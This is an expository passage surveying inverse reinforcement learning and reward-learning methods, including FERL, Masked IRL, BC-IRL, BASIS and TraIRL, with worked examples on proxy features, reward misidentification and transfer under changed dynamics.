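Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask a person to teach it the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for doing this by hand, known as FERL. A conference version followed in 2021, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account.

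The person teaches with feature traces, which are guided movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, with the feature never increasing on the way. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the cup directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person does not have to assign a numerical feature value to any state, which people do unreliably.

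A small neural network φ then learns to compute the feature from the raw state, which consists mainly of the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects. For two states s and s′, the model's probability that the feature is stronger in s is

P(s above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

Training uses two kinds of pairs of states. Within a trace, each earlier state should rank above each later one. If φ is 2 in the earlier state and 0 in the later one, the probability of the correct order is 0.88 and the penalty, −log 0.88, is 0.13. If the values are reversed, the penalty is 2.13. Across traces, the starting states should all have the same high value and the final states the same low value, so training pushes the probability towards one half for a pair of starting states or a pair of final states. A person can also mark a trace as starting or ending partway up the scale.

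A few traces provide a lot of training data this way. The traces averaged 31 states, and 31 states form 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of matching starts and ends.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. Suppose the push in the laptop example lowers the total of the new closeness feature from 2 to 0.5. The update changes only the weight of the feature that changed most, so closeness gets a weight of −1.5 and height keeps its correct weight of −1. The robot then plans a new path.

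### What the network learned from traces

The researchers first tested whether the network learned six features correctly, including the cup's tilt, closeness to a laptop, and "proxemics", a measure of closeness to a person that extends further in front of them than to the side. They compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

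One of the six tests used a laptop position that was absent from training. The training traces came from several other positions, so the network had to learn closeness to the laptop rather than to a particular spot on the table. It did this well, but with 40 traces, twice as many as for the ordinary laptop feature. A hand-written formula for the distance between cup and laptop would have worked for any laptop position without training.

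The raw inputs also included numbers that were irrelevant to a given feature. The full state had 27 position coordinates and nine numbers for the hand's orientation, and the researchers gave the network only one of these groups, depending on the feature. When the network received all 36 numbers, it picked up accidental correlations and learned the proxemics feature and the feature for the moved laptop much less well. An automatic rule for choosing the group was right about 85% of the time. So the method for supplying missing features still depended on someone choosing the right inputs.

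### Comparison with deep IRL

The alternative to teaching the feature separately is to train a neural network to learn the whole reward from full demonstrations. The group compared FERL with a deep version of MaxEnt on three tasks, in which the missing feature was closeness to the laptop, distance from the table or proxemics. In each task, the true reward gave equal weight to one known feature and the missing one. The cup's tilt was also a known feature, but its true weight was zero, so it served as a distractor. The deep network received both the known features and the raw positions.

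FERL learned from up to ten traces, and deep MaxEnt from up to ten demonstrations. A demonstration had 61 states on average, about twice as many as a trace, so deep MaxEnt had more data from the same number of examples. FERL's rewards were still closer to the true reward on the 10,000 test positions, however many examples the methods received (p < 0.0001). FERL improved steadily with more traces, while deep MaxEnt did not, and its results varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. FERL's rewards also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

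Bobu and colleagues convincingly explain the difference. A good demonstration never passes over the laptop, so it contains no direct information about how bad that would be, whereas a trace starts there. A trace also ranks the states along the way, while a demonstration is evidence only of a path's total reward. But ten demonstrations are very few for a deep network, and the researchers acknowledge that its disadvantage might disappear with more.

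In a second set of tests, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. FERL had up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations for learning the weights, while deep MaxEnt had up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. FERL's rewards were again more accurate overall. Its paths were not significantly better across all three tasks, because deep MaxEnt did just as well when the reward depended only on distance from the table. The difference in paths was significant after leaving that task out. This result is plausible, but weaker than one from the planned analysis.

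### Features taught by novices

An expert in the method had provided the traces for these tests. The group also recruited 12 novices, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, the novices used a mouse to move a simulated arm instead of guiding a real one. After practising on another feature, each novice taught the table, laptop and proxemics features, using ten traces for each.

The novices' features were far better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). With only 12 people, the second result does not show that the two were equally good, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

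When one feature was missing, rewards built with a novice's feature were still more accurate than those of deep MaxEnt (p < 0.0001), even though deep MaxEnt learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. When the robot started with no features and had to combine several from novices, FERL had no significant advantage, probably because errors in the separate features added up. Bobu and colleagues hope that novices would do better with a real arm than with a mouse, which several participants complained about. We cannot tell from this study whether they would.

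The researchers told the novices which features to teach. A person at home would have to notice that the robot lacks a feature, work out which one, and think of movements that show it. This is easy for distance from a laptop but hard for something like comfort. A feature that switches on suddenly at a boundary is also awkward to teach with gradual traces. A badly taught feature can make the reward worse, and Bobu and colleagues mention that someone could teach a wrong feature on purpose. They suggest showing people what the robot has learned before it uses the new feature.

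The comparisons with deep MaxEnt also test transfer only in a limited way. They use new arm positions, starts and goals within one workspace, and the test with the moved laptop measured a single feature, not a complete reward. A stronger test would be to teach the robot the reward in one kitchen and run it in another, with the laptop, table and person all in new places.

### Using language to say what matters

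Describing a preference is often easier than demonstrating a feature. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a large language model to turn a spoken or written instruction into a list of the parts of the state that matter. A single neural network takes the instruction as an extra input and learns the rewards for many different preferences.

The state in their task has 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. For "stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark the hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward network if its output changes:

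total loss = MaxEnt loss + λ × (changes in reward caused by noise in irrelevant numbers).

For a linear reward, the expected penalty in each state is λ/2 times the size of the weight on each irrelevant number, because the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and so averages ½. Learner 3 in the mud example split its weight evenly between mud and darkness. If an instruction had marked darkness as irrelevant, moving all the weight to mud would have removed the penalty without worsening the fit, and the learner would have stayed out of the mud in the new domain.

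The same mechanism could help in the example where the cup avoided both the laptop and the person. If the person says "keep it away from me", the mask marks the laptop as irrelevant, and training discourages a reward that depends on the laptop.

Hwang and colleagues use a penalty rather than the simpler approach of deleting the irrelevant numbers, because the language model sometimes makes mistakes. The network could never recover a number deleted in error, but strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a penalty based on a wrong mask.

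If an instruction is vague, such as "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the demonstrator was avoiding. If the demonstration went around the table, the model can expand the instruction to "stay away from the table". If several explanations fit, training uses all of them, so when a demonstration happens to avoid both the laptop and the person, a vague instruction would leave it unclear which one mattered.

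Hwang and colleagues simulated people with preferences about five properties, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A person could like, dislike or ignore each property, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where all five are ignored. They sampled from these for training and evaluation and generated paths in 20 arrangements of the objects. In simulation and on a real arm, they report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, with up to 4.7 times less data. These best-case figures do not separate transfer to new preferences from transfer to new arrangements. The comparison also does not include FERL, so it does not show whether a sentence or a set of traces is the better way to teach a feature.

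Varying the arrangement matters for transfer even with a perfect mask. If the laptop always stood in the same place, the network could learn to avoid that place using only the position of the hand, which the mask correctly marks as relevant, and the reward would then fail if someone moved the laptop. A mask identifies the relevant inputs, but the network still has to learn from the demonstrations how the reward depends on them, whereas feature traces teach that dependence directly.

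A mask also cannot add an input. The 19 numbers do not include whether the mug is full, so even if a person clearly asks the robot to be careful only with full mugs, the robot cannot tell them from empty ones.

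## Rewards learned from raw states instead of chosen features

Most of the learners described so far depended on a person to choose their features. A neural network can instead learn features from the raw state, such as positions and velocities or the pixels of a camera image. The deep version of MaxEnt did this on Objectworld with some success.

A network that computes a reward usually ends in a weighted sum, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of outputs from the previous layer. The reward is still linear in its features, but training sets the features as well as the weights. If the raw state is complete, no property is missing, and the network can in principle form any composite. But the other two faults get worse, because every irrelevant number in the state is a distractor and every coincidence in the training domain offers a proxy. A network given camera images of the walker's grid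 could learn a feature for mud or one for darkness, and both would fit the demonstrations equally well. Darkness is probably easier to compute, since it only requires averaging the image's brightness.

According to *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), early IRL work relied on hand-made features because many different rewards over raw observations are consistent with the same demonstrations. The training objective measures only how well a reward fits those demonstrations, so it does not favour features that also hold elsewhere.

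### Rewards that are high only near the demonstrations

With a flexible network, MaxEnt can learn the wrong reward even when there is no proxy. The probabilities of all possible paths add up to 1, so MaxEnt can make the demonstrated paths more probable by lowering the reward of everything the expert did not do.

Suppose a robot can take three paths. Under a reward that penalises distance from the goal, the direct path totals −3 and two wandering paths total −5 and −6, so MaxEnt gives the direct path a probability of about 84%. If every demonstration follows the direct path, the network can fit them better by giving every place off that path the same very low value. Both wandering paths then total −20, and the probability of the direct path rises to almost 1. But a robot that starts somewhere else can't use this reward to tell which way to go. A learner whose only feature was distance could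 not make this mistake, because its reward would still increase towards the goal from everywhere, however much it increased the weight on distance.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect on a small navigation task. A point moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre, and the learner gets four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner. They tested several MaxEnt-based methods, including adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward AIRL learned looks like an X, with high values along the four paths and low values everywhere else.

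Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. It repeats two steps:

1. Update the policy so that it collects more of the current reward.
2. Compare the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, and change the reward so that the same update would have brought the two closer together.

For example, suppose the expert moves 1 unit towards the goal and the learner's policy does not move. One update under the current reward changes the policy's move to 0.2, so the squared mismatch is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A reward with twice the slope would have changed the move to 0.4 and reduced the mismatch to 0.36, so BC-IRL makes the slope steeper. The policy explores widely while it learns, so the reward has to guide it in every state it visits. On the navigation task, BC-IRL learned a smooth reward that peaks near the goal.

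To test transfer, Szot and colleagues froze each reward and used it to train a new policy from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. With BC-IRL's reward, the point finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for a version of MaxEnt that computes the path probabilities exactly. These averages come from three runs, and the standard errors for AIRL and exact MaxEnt are larger than their averages. Exact MaxEnt did nearly as badly from the original starting positions (0.30), so the new positions were not the main cause of its error.

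AIRL's reward eventually worked: after three times as much training, the new policy came within 0.08 of the goal. The arms of the X meet there, so the reward had its maximum in almost the right place, but it did little to guide the policy there. With the walker, more training would only have made it avoid darkness more reliably. The expected value difference, which compares optimal policies, would be small for AIRL's reward on this task.

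BC-IRL's advantage also shrank when the researchers put an obstacle in the way. Its average was then 0.79, against 0.83 for exact MaxEnt.

The clearest results come from a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which must bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. The learners received 100 demonstrations with goals inside a 20 cm cube. The researchers then trained new policies for goals in larger cubes. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the success rate of behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward.

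| Side of the cube | BC-IRL's reward | AIRL's reward | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm (training) | 100% | 96% | – |
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the training cube, AIRL's reward did no better than copying the demonstrated actions, although the hope of better transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. More demonstrations from the training cube did not help either. In a separate comparison on the largest cube, AIRL succeeded 42% of the time with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100. However, AIRL's reward still worked well in the 40 cm cube, where seven eighths of the volume was new.

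The second robot task, in which three fingers must each reach a point, has no success rates. From new starting positions, BC-IRL's final error was about 0.006 and AIRL's was about 0.012. But AIRL's error was already 0.005 higher in training, so this task suggests that AIRL's reward was worse overall and gives little sign that it transferred worse.

BC-IRL therefore improves on rewards that are uninformative away from the demonstrations, but it cannot remove a proxy. If a reward based on mud and one based on darkness lead the policy to the same actions in the demonstrated states, those actions match the demonstrations equally well, and nothing in BC-IRL would favor the reward based on mud.

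### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked directly for proxies. Their learner fits a neural network to labels that mark the better path in each pair. Because it learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations, it is not an IRL algorithm. It uses the same formula that Bobu and colleagues used to learn a feature from traces, with the total rewards of two paths in place of the feature values of two states.

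The researchers generated the comparisons synthetically. They trained an expert policy on a known true reward, mixed in different amounts of random action to get 324 paths of varying quality, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of paths. They measured the learned reward's accuracy on 1,770 pairs made from other paths. They then froze the learned reward, trained a policy on it, and counted how often that policy succeeded at the task.

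| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Behaviour under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Folds the arm and spins |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moves the spoon towards and even behind the head |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turns the last section of the robot's arm in circles |

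The failure came from the learned reward, not from the training of the policies. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning policy a score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4. Under the true reward, the spinning policy scored −42.7 and the other policy −5.6.

The feeding robot shows how a proxy can fit the training data this accurately. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, and suppose that the true reward is −|d|. Almost all the training paths stay in front of the face, where the proxy −d equals the true reward. At 10 cm in front, both rewards are −10. At 10 cm behind, the true reward is still −10 but the proxy gives +10, so a policy trained on the proxy keeps going past the mouth. Testing on new pairs can't reveal this if their paths also stay in front of the face. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion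 in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar case from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin always lies to the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin, even though they receive the true reward in training.

The spinning arm had a different cause. In the training trajectories, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds. If the weight is 0.1, a speed of 2 adds only 0.2 to the reward, but a speed of 100 adds 10. The policy learned to spin because this brought more reward than reaching for the target. The domain's rules had not changed, but optimizing the reward took the arm into states that the comparisons hardly covered.

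In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target and on the effort of the motors, so inputs such as joint speed, the angles of the arm and the position of the target are distractors. The policy did much better when Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, and the more they left in, the worse it did. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its proxy came from a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

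Neither more data nor larger networks reliably helped. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised the accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true score fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

The itch-scratching task suggests that a network may not find composite features by itself. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target far enough from the previous point of contact and without pressing too hard. The network received all the numbers needed to work this out, but it failed even after the researchers removed the distractors, added data and enlarged the network. Performance improved drastically when they added one hand-made feature, "scratched", which the network could have represented but didn't learn in training.

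A missing feature was just as damaging. In a separate set of feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network's input included what happened to the food. Without that information, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so the policy hardly needed it to control the robot, and leaving it out harmed the learned reward.

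These results do not measure how common the problem is, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show it. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger sets of comparisons produced a roughly correct reward.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to IRL. First, comparisons include bad paths, whereas an expert's demonstrations contain almost none, so an IRL learner has even less evidence about what to avoid. Second, many IRL algorithms keep correcting the reward while the policy learns. If the policy started to spin, which the expert never does, the algorithm would lower the reward for spinning. Tien and colleagues froze the reward before training the policy, which removes this correction. Transfer also removes it, because the new domain has no expert to compare with. Their experiment is therefore a better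 model of using a learned reward in a new domain than of learning the reward.

### Features learned from several tasks

Experience with related tasks might determine the features if one set of demonstrations cannot. Abdulhai and colleagues' algorithm, BASIS, first trains on several simulated tasks with known rewards. It learns one list of features φ for all the tasks and a separate list of weights wₖ for each task k, so that φ·wₖ predicts the task's reward. Any property that affects the reward in one of these tasks must appear in φ in some form.

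BASIS also learns to predict the feature expectations that follow from each action, known as successor features. When it observes an expert with an unknown goal, it keeps φ, starts from the average of the old weights, and adjusts the weights and the successor features until the expert's actions look probable.

In one test, the learner had practised picking one type of fruit per task. The new expert had an 80% preference for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green. BASIS beat the competing methods' best results with less than a third as many demonstrations, but after 10,000 demonstrations it still had a loss of 15 against an expert total of 40. In a driving test with a new combination of preferred speed, distance and lane, its car kept to the left lane 80% of the time, as the expert wanted, compared with 60% for the best of the other methods.

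BASIS did worse without the practice tasks, so the shared features helped. However, on fruit picking and highway driving, even the version without practice matched or beat all the competing methods, so the shared features explain only part of BASIS's lead.

The practice tasks share the same states and dynamics and differ only in their goals, which limits what they can teach. If every muddy cell in the simulator is dark, then a task that penalises mud and a task that penalises darkness have identical rewards, and no number of such tasks will separate the two properties. The designer also has to choose practice tasks that are relevant to the expert, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this as the limitation of their approach. If no practice task involves flowerbeds, training creates no pressure for φ to represent them.

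### Features shared by several domains

In the walker's example, separating mud from darkness took a second domain in which they did not coincide. Suppose a proxy coincides with the relevant property by chance in half of all domains. The probability that it does so in every training domain is 1/2 with one domain, but only about 3% with five. Adding domains does not help if the proxy coincides with the property in every available one, so the choice of domains matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that chooses the dynamics for further demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

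Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use several domains to learn the features themselves. Their example is the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run with two of its legs disabled. A reward that depends on how the legs move will suit one pair of disabled legs and not another. The torso moves in much the same way whichever legs are disabled, so a reward based on its movement should transfer.

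The method, TraIRL, must learn this from demonstrations with two different injuries. An encoder network compresses the state from either domain into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each domain is trained to reconstruct the full state from that list. A discriminator network learns from both domains at once to distinguish the expert's compressed states from the learner's, and this training also updates the encoder. The reward depends only on the compressed state, and training adjusts it until the learner's compressed states are distributed like the expert's in both domains.

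Gui and Doshi then used the learned reward to train new policies for the Ant and the Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, in domains with no demonstrations. The table shows these policies' true reward as a share of the expert's. It also shows the share for I2L, the strongest competing method, which is designed for changed dynamics but has no shared encoder.

| Robot | Domain | TraIRL | I2L |
|---|---|---|---|
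| Half Cheetah | Training: rear leg disabled | 87% | 87% |
| Half Cheetah | Training: front leg disabled | 79% | 82% |
| Half Cheetah | New: no leg disabled | 91% | 70% |
| Ant | Training: legs 1 and 2 disabled | 82% | 85% |
| Ant | Training: legs 0 and 3 disabled | 89% | 84% |
| Ant | New: legs 1 and 3 disabled | 87% | 77% |
| Ant | New: legs 0 and 2 disabled | 88% | 73% |

The two methods score about equally in the training domains, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which would transfer better. The same was true in Levine and colleagues' highway experiments.

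It is less certain that the encoder succeeded because it found features like the torso's movement. As evidence that it removed differences between domains, Gui and Doshi report that the experts' compressed states lie closer together across domains than their raw states do. For the two training domains of the Half Cheetah, compression reduces the distance from 1.37 to 0.36. But all six distances they report shrink by a factor of 3.8 to 5.4, and an encoder that simply output smaller numbers would have a similar effect. Their plots are better evidence, since the compressed states from the two training domains mix together while the raw states form separate clusters.

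They also learned a reward from a robot feeding a person, once with the person sitting still and once with tremors, and tested it on the task of scratching an itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, against −1.2 for the expert and −10.1 for I2L. Because the place to reach had changed, they gave every method in this test an extra reward for reaching the goal. The learned reward therefore didn't have to identify the new goal.

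In a follow-up, *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested TraIRL on four simulated robots. When the goal stayed fixed and the dynamics were new, TraIRL reached 96% to 98% of the expert's reward. It reached only 50% to 57% when the new domain combined dynamics and a goal that had each occurred in training but never together.

Suppose a robot's training domains are a slippery floor with a slow target speed, a slippery floor with a fast one, and a rough floor with a slow one. Every demonstration on the rough floor is slow, so the movements typical of a rough floor become a proxy for the slow goal. A reward that includes this proxy will slow the robot down when it has to run fast on the rough floor.

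ConTraIRL uses two encoders to separate dynamics from goals. It trains one to give similar outputs for the same dynamics whatever the goal, and the other to give similar outputs for the same goal whatever the dynamics. The reward for a new combination, such as running fast on a rough floor, then uses what the first encoder learned about the floor and what the second learned about running fast. This raised the scores to between 93% and 97%.

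ConTraIRL needs a lot of extra information to reach the scores above. Someone has to label the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the movement in the demonstrations. The method also needs some of the expert's states from the new domain, and those scores used 20% of the states from one expert path. On the Half Cheetah, halving that share reduced ConTraIRL's score from 95% to 53%. Without any expert states from the new domain, it scored 4%, and no other method scored above 6%.

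## Correct features and changed dynamics

Learner 3's walk through the mud showed that correct features do not guarantee transfer. This is because several sets of weights may fit the same demonstrations but can lead to different behavior when the dynamics change. The resulting failure looks like one caused by poor features, but it needs a different remedy.

### A button and a lamp

Suppose a room has a button, a cord and a lamp. At each step, a person can press the button, pull the cord or wait. In training, pressing the button always lights the lamp for that step, and the cord does nothing. The person wants light, so the true reward is 1 for each step with light. A reward of 1 for each press would lead to the same behaviour. Then an electrician disconnects the button and connects the cord instead.

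| Action | Training: reward for light | Training: reward for pressing | Rewired: reward for light | Rewired: reward for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull the cord | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rewired room, the person pulls the cord. A robot that learned the reward for pressing keeps pressing the button, which no longer works, and loses 1 per step.

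If the robot's only feature is "pressing", the problem is the feature, and more demonstrations won't help. In the rewired room, the person prefers using the cord to waiting. Neither action involves pressing, so no weight on that feature can explain the preference.

If the robot has both "pressing" and "light" as features, the problem is the training data, which show only how much better pressing is than waiting. That difference is the sum of the two weights. Under MaxEnt, the person's choice frequencies show that the sum is 1, and a robot whose weights start equal gives each feature 0.5, as Learner 3 did with mud and darkness. The robot is then indifferent between the button and the cord in the rewired room. Demonstrations in that room would separate the two weights, because they would show that pressing there is worth no more than waiting.

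A robot whose only feature is "light" does not need a second room, because that feature allows only one explanation of the presses, which happens to be correct.

### Potential shaping and redistribution over next states

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly which rewards are interchangeable in this way. Two rewards of the form R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, rank all policies in the same order in a given domain if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The simplest operation is multiplication by a positive constant.

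Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this term is the same for every policy.

The cancellation works under any dynamics if the reward can depend on s′. Many learners store a reward only for each state and action, so the shaping term has to use the average of Φ(s′) under the training dynamics. Suppose γ is 0.9, Φ is 10 at a station and 0 elsewhere, and turning left at a crossroads leads to the station. Shaping adds 9 to turning left and subtracts 10 from every action that leaves the station. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9 and cancels the 9. In a town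 where turning left leads to a canal, the learned reward still adds 9 to turning left, but the agent doesn't arrive at the station, so no later penalty cancels the bonus.

A change in the discount factor also stops the shaping terms from cancelling. Suppose an agent chooses once between room A, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and room B, which gives none. With γ = 0.5, a potential of 10 in room A adds 5 to the reward for entering it and lowers the reward for each later step there from 1 to −4. Room A's total is 5 − 4 = 1, the same as without shaping. With the same shaped rewards and γ = 0.9, the total becomes 5 − 36 = −31, so the agent chooses room B, even though room A's total under the true reward is 9.

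The remaining operation redistributes reward over next states. It can change R(s, a, s′) in any way that preserves the average for each state and action:

average of R₂(s, a, s′) over s′ = average of R₁(s, a, s′) over s′.

The reward for light and the reward for pressing differ by such a redistribution. In training, the lamp is always lit after a press, so the reward for a press that leaves it dark can be any number.

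When outcomes are random, the learned reward can even favor failure. Suppose a worn button lights the lamp on 80% of presses. A reward of 1 for light makes a press worth 0.8 on average. A reward of 0.5 for a press that lights the lamp and 2 for a press that fails gives the same average, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If the button then breaks completely, every press earns 2 under the second reward.

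### No guarantee for arbitrary dynamics

Skalse and Abate conclude that it is impossible, within their framework, to guarantee transfer to arbitrary dynamics or an arbitrary discount factor, even though the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. The result covers experts who always act optimally, experts who randomise as MaxEnt assumes, and experts who follow a similar model in which better actions are exponentially more likely.

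If an action in some state has different outcome probabilities in the new domain, then some bonus that depends on the outcome averages zero under the old probabilities but not under the new ones. For the worn button, the bonus is −0.5 for light and +2 for darkness. Adding any multiple of this bonus to the reward changes nothing that the learner could observe in training, but a large enough multiple makes the action look excellent or terrible in the new domain, depending on its sign.

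Changing only the starting states does no harm in this framework, because the learned reward already ranks the policies correctly from every state. AIRL did badly from new starting positions in Szot and colleagues' tests, but it had only a few demonstrations and limited training time, and the framework assumes no limit on either.

Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors surprising, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom establish which γ an observed expert used. People may not use a fixed γ at all. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite extensive evidence from the behavioural sciences that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes people better than exponential discounting.

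The impossibility result concerns exact guarantees, in which the learned reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate note in the 2023 paper that the optimal policies will presumably be similar if the dynamics or the discount factor change only slightly, but they leave that case to later work.

### Features as a restriction on the possible rewards

The proof also assumes that any reward function is possible. In the lamp room, a reward function consists of 12 numbers, one for each combination of two lamp states, three actions and two next lamp states. If the learner's only feature is "light", a single weight determines all 12 numbers, so the learner can represent far fewer reward functions. Every list of features restricts the possible rewards, and the restriction may exclude those that make transfer fail.

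Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the reward function, for example to functions that are linear in some features. Their impossibility results may not hold under such restrictions. For instance, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm.

The restriction helps only if the true reward is in the restricted set. Suppose the person in the lamp room is a child who likes pressing buttons and doesn't care about light. The "light" robot fits the child's behaviour perfectly in training but wrongly pulls the cord in the rewired room. Skalse and Abate's analysis depends on the same condition. If the true reward lies in the set with probability 1 − δ, and the learner picks a reward from the set whenever one fits, a guarantee proved for that set holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

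AIRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine's 2017 paper, can restrict the reward to depend only on the state. Potential shaping normally violates this restriction because the term it adds, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends on the next state. The shaped reward depends on s alone only if all the next states available from s have the same potential. If the domain is sufficiently well connected, Φ must then be the same everywhere, so shaping can only add a constant. AIRL therefore learns a state reward and a separate shaping term, and the designer transfers only the state reward.

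For their guarantee, Fu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. In the lamp room, the second assumption excludes the reward for pressing, since a press is an action. In the rocket example, it would exclude the true reward unless the state records hard acceleration, which is also an action. It doesn't help the walker, because mud and darkness are both properties of states, so it excludes neither.

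### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Restricting the rewards is unnecessary if demonstrations under other dynamics can identify the right one. Cao and colleagues, and later Rolland and colleagues (2022), show that this is possible when the dynamics are sufficiently diverse and the learner knows the policy of a MaxEnt expert. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two domains can be enough.

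How different do the domains have to be? Suppose the robot with both features sees the person in two rooms, one where the button always works and one where it works 90% of the time. The choice frequencies give it two equations:

w(press) + w(light) = 1 and w(press) + 0.9 w(light) = 0.9.

The solution is correct, with a weight of 0 on pressing and 1 on light. But the robot calculates the weight on light by multiplying the difference between the two right-hand sides by 10, so an error of 0.01 in either one becomes an error of 0.1 in the weight. In the rewired room, pressing is worth w(press) and the cord is worth w(light), so the robot could read off each weight separately.

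Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use angles to make this precise. In each domain, some changes to the reward weights don't affect the expert's behaviour, so demonstrations there leave those directions undetermined. In the room with the working button, one such change raises the weight on pressing and lowers the weight on light by the same amount. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises their two results. Demonstrations in two domains yield a reward that transfers to arbitrary dynamics if the domains' undetermined directions are far enough apart. If those directions nearly coincide, a reward learned in one domain transfers reliably to the other.

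The two lamp rooms with working buttons illustrate the second case. A robot with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from the first room values a press in the second room at 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and correctly prefers it to waiting. Rewards thus transfer easily between similar domains, but such domains provide little information about the reward.

### When only one set of demonstrations is available

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a learner that assumes no features and cannot get more demonstrations. The learner must act in the new domain without knowing which of the rewards that fit its demonstrations is the true one.

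They sort the existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any fitting reward and act on it, so in the rewired room they may press the dead button forever. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss. If the weights on pressing and light are non-negative and add up to 1, such a method would toss a coin between the button and the cord, which limits the expected loss to 0.5 per step. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss over all fitting rewards.

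Lazzati and Metelli average over the rewards that fit. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The learner can therefore plan with a single reward, the centroid of a bounded set of fitting rewards, and they derive a formula for this centroid. In the lamp room, weighting the rewards equally gives a centroid of 0.5 for each feature, so the robot is indifferent between the button and the cord. Averaging is a sensible way to hedge, but the robot still doesn't learn that the person wants light.

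The average also depends on how the method weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual choice, equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies over others before any demonstrations are observed. They construct weightings without this bias.

The method can assign any reward to any state and action, so the rewards it considers always include the true one. However, the learner needs the right model of the expert and, as with any table of rewards, the new domain must have the same states and actions as the old one.

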